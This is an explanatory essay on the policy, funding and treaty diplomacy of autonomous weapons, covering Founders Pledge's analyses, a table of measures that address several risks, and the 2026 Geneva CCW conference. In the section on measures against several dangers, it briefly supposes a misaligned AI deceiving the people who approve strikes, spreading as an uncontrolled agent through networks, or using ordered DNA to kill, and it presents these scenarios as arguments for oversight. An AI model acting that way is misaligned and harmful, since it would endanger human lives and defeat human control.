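Aguirre called autonomous weapons the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to agree on something, partly because few companies then profited from them. Bogosian expected that as the weapons proved useful in battle, defence companies would start lobbying and agreement would become harder. The war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's request for nearly 55 billion dollars have since made Bogosian's view look more accurate than Aguirre's.

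### Where Founders Pledge would put the money

Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give part of their wealth to charity. In 2022 its researcher Christian Ruhl wrote the *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, in which he agrees with Aguirre that the weapons deserve attention and with Bogosian that a ban is a poor use of money.

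Ruhl thought the greatest danger was war between major powers. He feared that decisions would be made faster, that officers would trust computers too readily, that more complex systems would have more accidents, and that military competition would make general AI less safe. The largest campaign groups concentrated on harm to civilians, so few people studied these strategic risks, and they had little funding.

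Autonomous weapons could kill indirectly by making nuclear war more likely. With the middle values from Aguirre's debate, the assumed rise of a tenth in the risk of nuclear war adds 40 million expected deaths. If 10 million dollars removed only 0.05 percent of that extra risk, it would save 20,000 expected lives, twice as many as the same sum saves from drone massacres in the example. But it is very hard to know whether a grant has made a war less likely.

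Ruhl recommended funding research on strategic risks, as well as confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to avoid misunderstanding each other, usually without giving up any weapons. In 1972, for example, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules and signals for ships that met at sea. Ruhl advised donors to focus on the states most likely to build and use autonomous systems, possibly starting with talks between two countries, instead of trying to include every state.

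In *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), Matt Lerner, head of research at Founders Pledge, looked back at the report. Metaculus had asked whether an autonomous weapon would be used in an assassination by 2025, and the question resolved as no. Metaculus now gives a 75 percent chance that such weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Such an attack would be a terrible crime, but killing a million people would take 20,000 attacks with 50 deaths each.

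Lerner also writes that Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for around 1,000 dollars, not far above Aguirre's figure of 400. That is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's own figures of about 19 drones per casualty and an average of 1,400 dollars per drone, which put the cost at more than 25,000 dollars per casualty. The true cost is probably lower because many of those drones had other tasks, but 1,000 dollars looks like the cost of a very successful attack.

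Lerner's main example of success is a public agreement between President Biden and President Xi Jinping that humans should stay in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A similar commitment entered American law a few weeks later. Founders Pledge had funded talks between unofficial American and Chinese representatives before the agreement. Those talks may have helped, but the two governments had strong reasons of their own to make the promise, and Lerner offers no way to separate the two influences.

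Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* records grants totalling 1.67 million dollars to ten recipients that year, for work on several kinds of global risk. The Pentagon's request for autonomous weapons is about 33,000 times as large. An extra million dollars could therefore noticeably increase the number of people studying the risks, even if it had no visible effect on the number of weapons.

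### Measures that help against several dangers

Some measures reduce more than one of the three dangers, although the example assumes that money spent on one does nothing about the others.

| Measure | Drone massacres | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI takeover or coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | no effect | no effect | main purpose | helps if the AI would use disease |
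| Limits on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | main purpose | little effect | no effect | some help |
| Crisis channels between rivals | little effect | main purpose | some help | some help |
| Human control of force | strong help | strong help | no effect | strong help |

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This screening is unrelated to drones, but it might hinder a misaligned AI, because an AI trying to kill people with a disease would also need somebody to make the genetic material.

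Limits on anti-personnel weapons would do little to prevent nuclear war, because they would not cover missile defences, submarine-hunting drones or nuclear command systems. But they are the measure most likely to make a massacre harder, since they would keep factories from mass-producing the weapons best suited to one and allow governments to restrict their sale.

A crisis channel is a direct line between governments, staffed at both ends by people who know how to use it. If an autonomous drone shot down an airliner, one government could tell the other that it had not ordered the attack. The same officials could exchange information about an unexplained outbreak or an uncontrolled AI agent in both countries' networks. But they can share only what they know, and the other side may not believe them.

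Requiring human control of force helps in most of these cases because it makes attacks depend on people again. If someone has to approve each strike, an attacker with 200,000 drones needs many helpers, and a general planning a coup needs soldiers who will obey. A misaligned AI would have to deceive people who might notice. The requirement protects less when officers have only seconds to decide, and it fails when they support the massacre.

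Measures that serve several purposes also suit donors who don't know which danger is greatest. In *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, Ruhl (2022) put war between great powers, nuclear weapons, AI and biological risks under one budget, and expected international stability to affect several of them at once. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* adds a practical reason to start with military systems: officials in Washington already treat them as a matter of national security and may be readier to act on them than on AI safety in general.

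The dangers still compete for skilled people, mainly diplomats and senior officials, who can attend only one meeting at a time. Specialists are harder to divert, because a biologist who designs better DNA screening can't easily switch to nuclear command systems. The distraction argument is therefore much stronger for political attention than for specialists' work.

### What companies, scientific reviews and treaties cover

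AI companies mostly plan for dangers that their own products could contribute to. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework tracked capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but had no threshold for guiding weapons. Anthropic dealt with autonomous weapons through the terms of its contracts, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon. A chatbot might help somebody make a pathogen, whereas the software a drone uses to follow a truck for 500 metres comes from other companies and runs on a cheap chip. The difference in treatment therefore does not show that AI companies consider drones less dangerous than disease.

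The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a similar limit. It deals with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of work. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI, but not small programs built only to steer drones. Readers who took it for a complete ranking of the dangers from AI would underestimate the danger from autonomous weapons simply because of the report's scope.

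Governments have banned both biological and chemical weapons but treated them very differently. The biological treaty of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained about the United States and Ukraine in 2022, and the council rejected its proposal for an investigation. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, partly because it doubted that they would catch cheats.

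The 1993 chemical weapons treaty created an organisation in The Hague whose inspectors visit declared stockpiles and factories. Members can also demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The system still has gaps. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stocks, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had gone on to use chemical weapons.

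The stronger treaty therefore covers chemical weapons, which are less likely than biological ones to cause a global catastrophe. Governments seem to have agreed to inspections where they were practical, since a chemical arsenal needs tonnes of material and large plants, while a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow a pathogen. Autonomous weapons look more like biological ones in this respect. A software update could turn a remotely flown drone into an autonomous one overnight, so counting drones would reveal little, and inspectors would need access to code or to records of who approved each strike. A treaty modelled on the 1972 one, as Aguirre suggests, may therefore also lack inspections.

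### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument but had not decided whether it would be legally binding.

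Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). The conference can adopt only what all 128 members agree to, so one objection was enough to block the proposal.

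Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last two days. His account is the most detailed, but it is partisan, because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand. After midnight this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

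At about 2 a.m., the draft still included an instruction for governments to negotiate and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The final decision gives a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument. They will also recommend its legal status, and a binding protocol remains possible, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though it fell well short of the treaty Guterres had asked for. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the talks would clarify which weapons international law allows governments to ban and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak. Any member can again block whatever the experts recommend in 2028.

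Russia and the United States were the main opponents of a binding treaty. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had stalled on purpose, while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. According to the Guardian report, relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* (2026), Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, but European and NATO countries, along with Ukraine, China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. Both statements can be true only if some governments would accept a protocol negotiated by others but did not want to ask for one.

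A change made two months earlier may matter more than the word "negotiate". RBC-Ukraine reported that in September the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the experts' draft, and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That check was a form of human control, which helps against more of the dangers than any other measure. A binding treaty without it might do less for human survival than a voluntary promise that included it, if the major powers kept that promise.

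Supporters of a treaty could now pursue one outside the CCW, as governments did when they agreed to ban cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that governments could agree on a treaty within 15 months, and dismissed an American suggestion to spend five years on the mandate.

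A treaty made this way would probably begin without the United States and Russia. It could still make the weapons harder for small states and armed groups to buy, because most of the countries that might sell them parts would have promised not to help. It would do much less about the danger of war between nuclear powers, since the governments that could start one would not have signed it.
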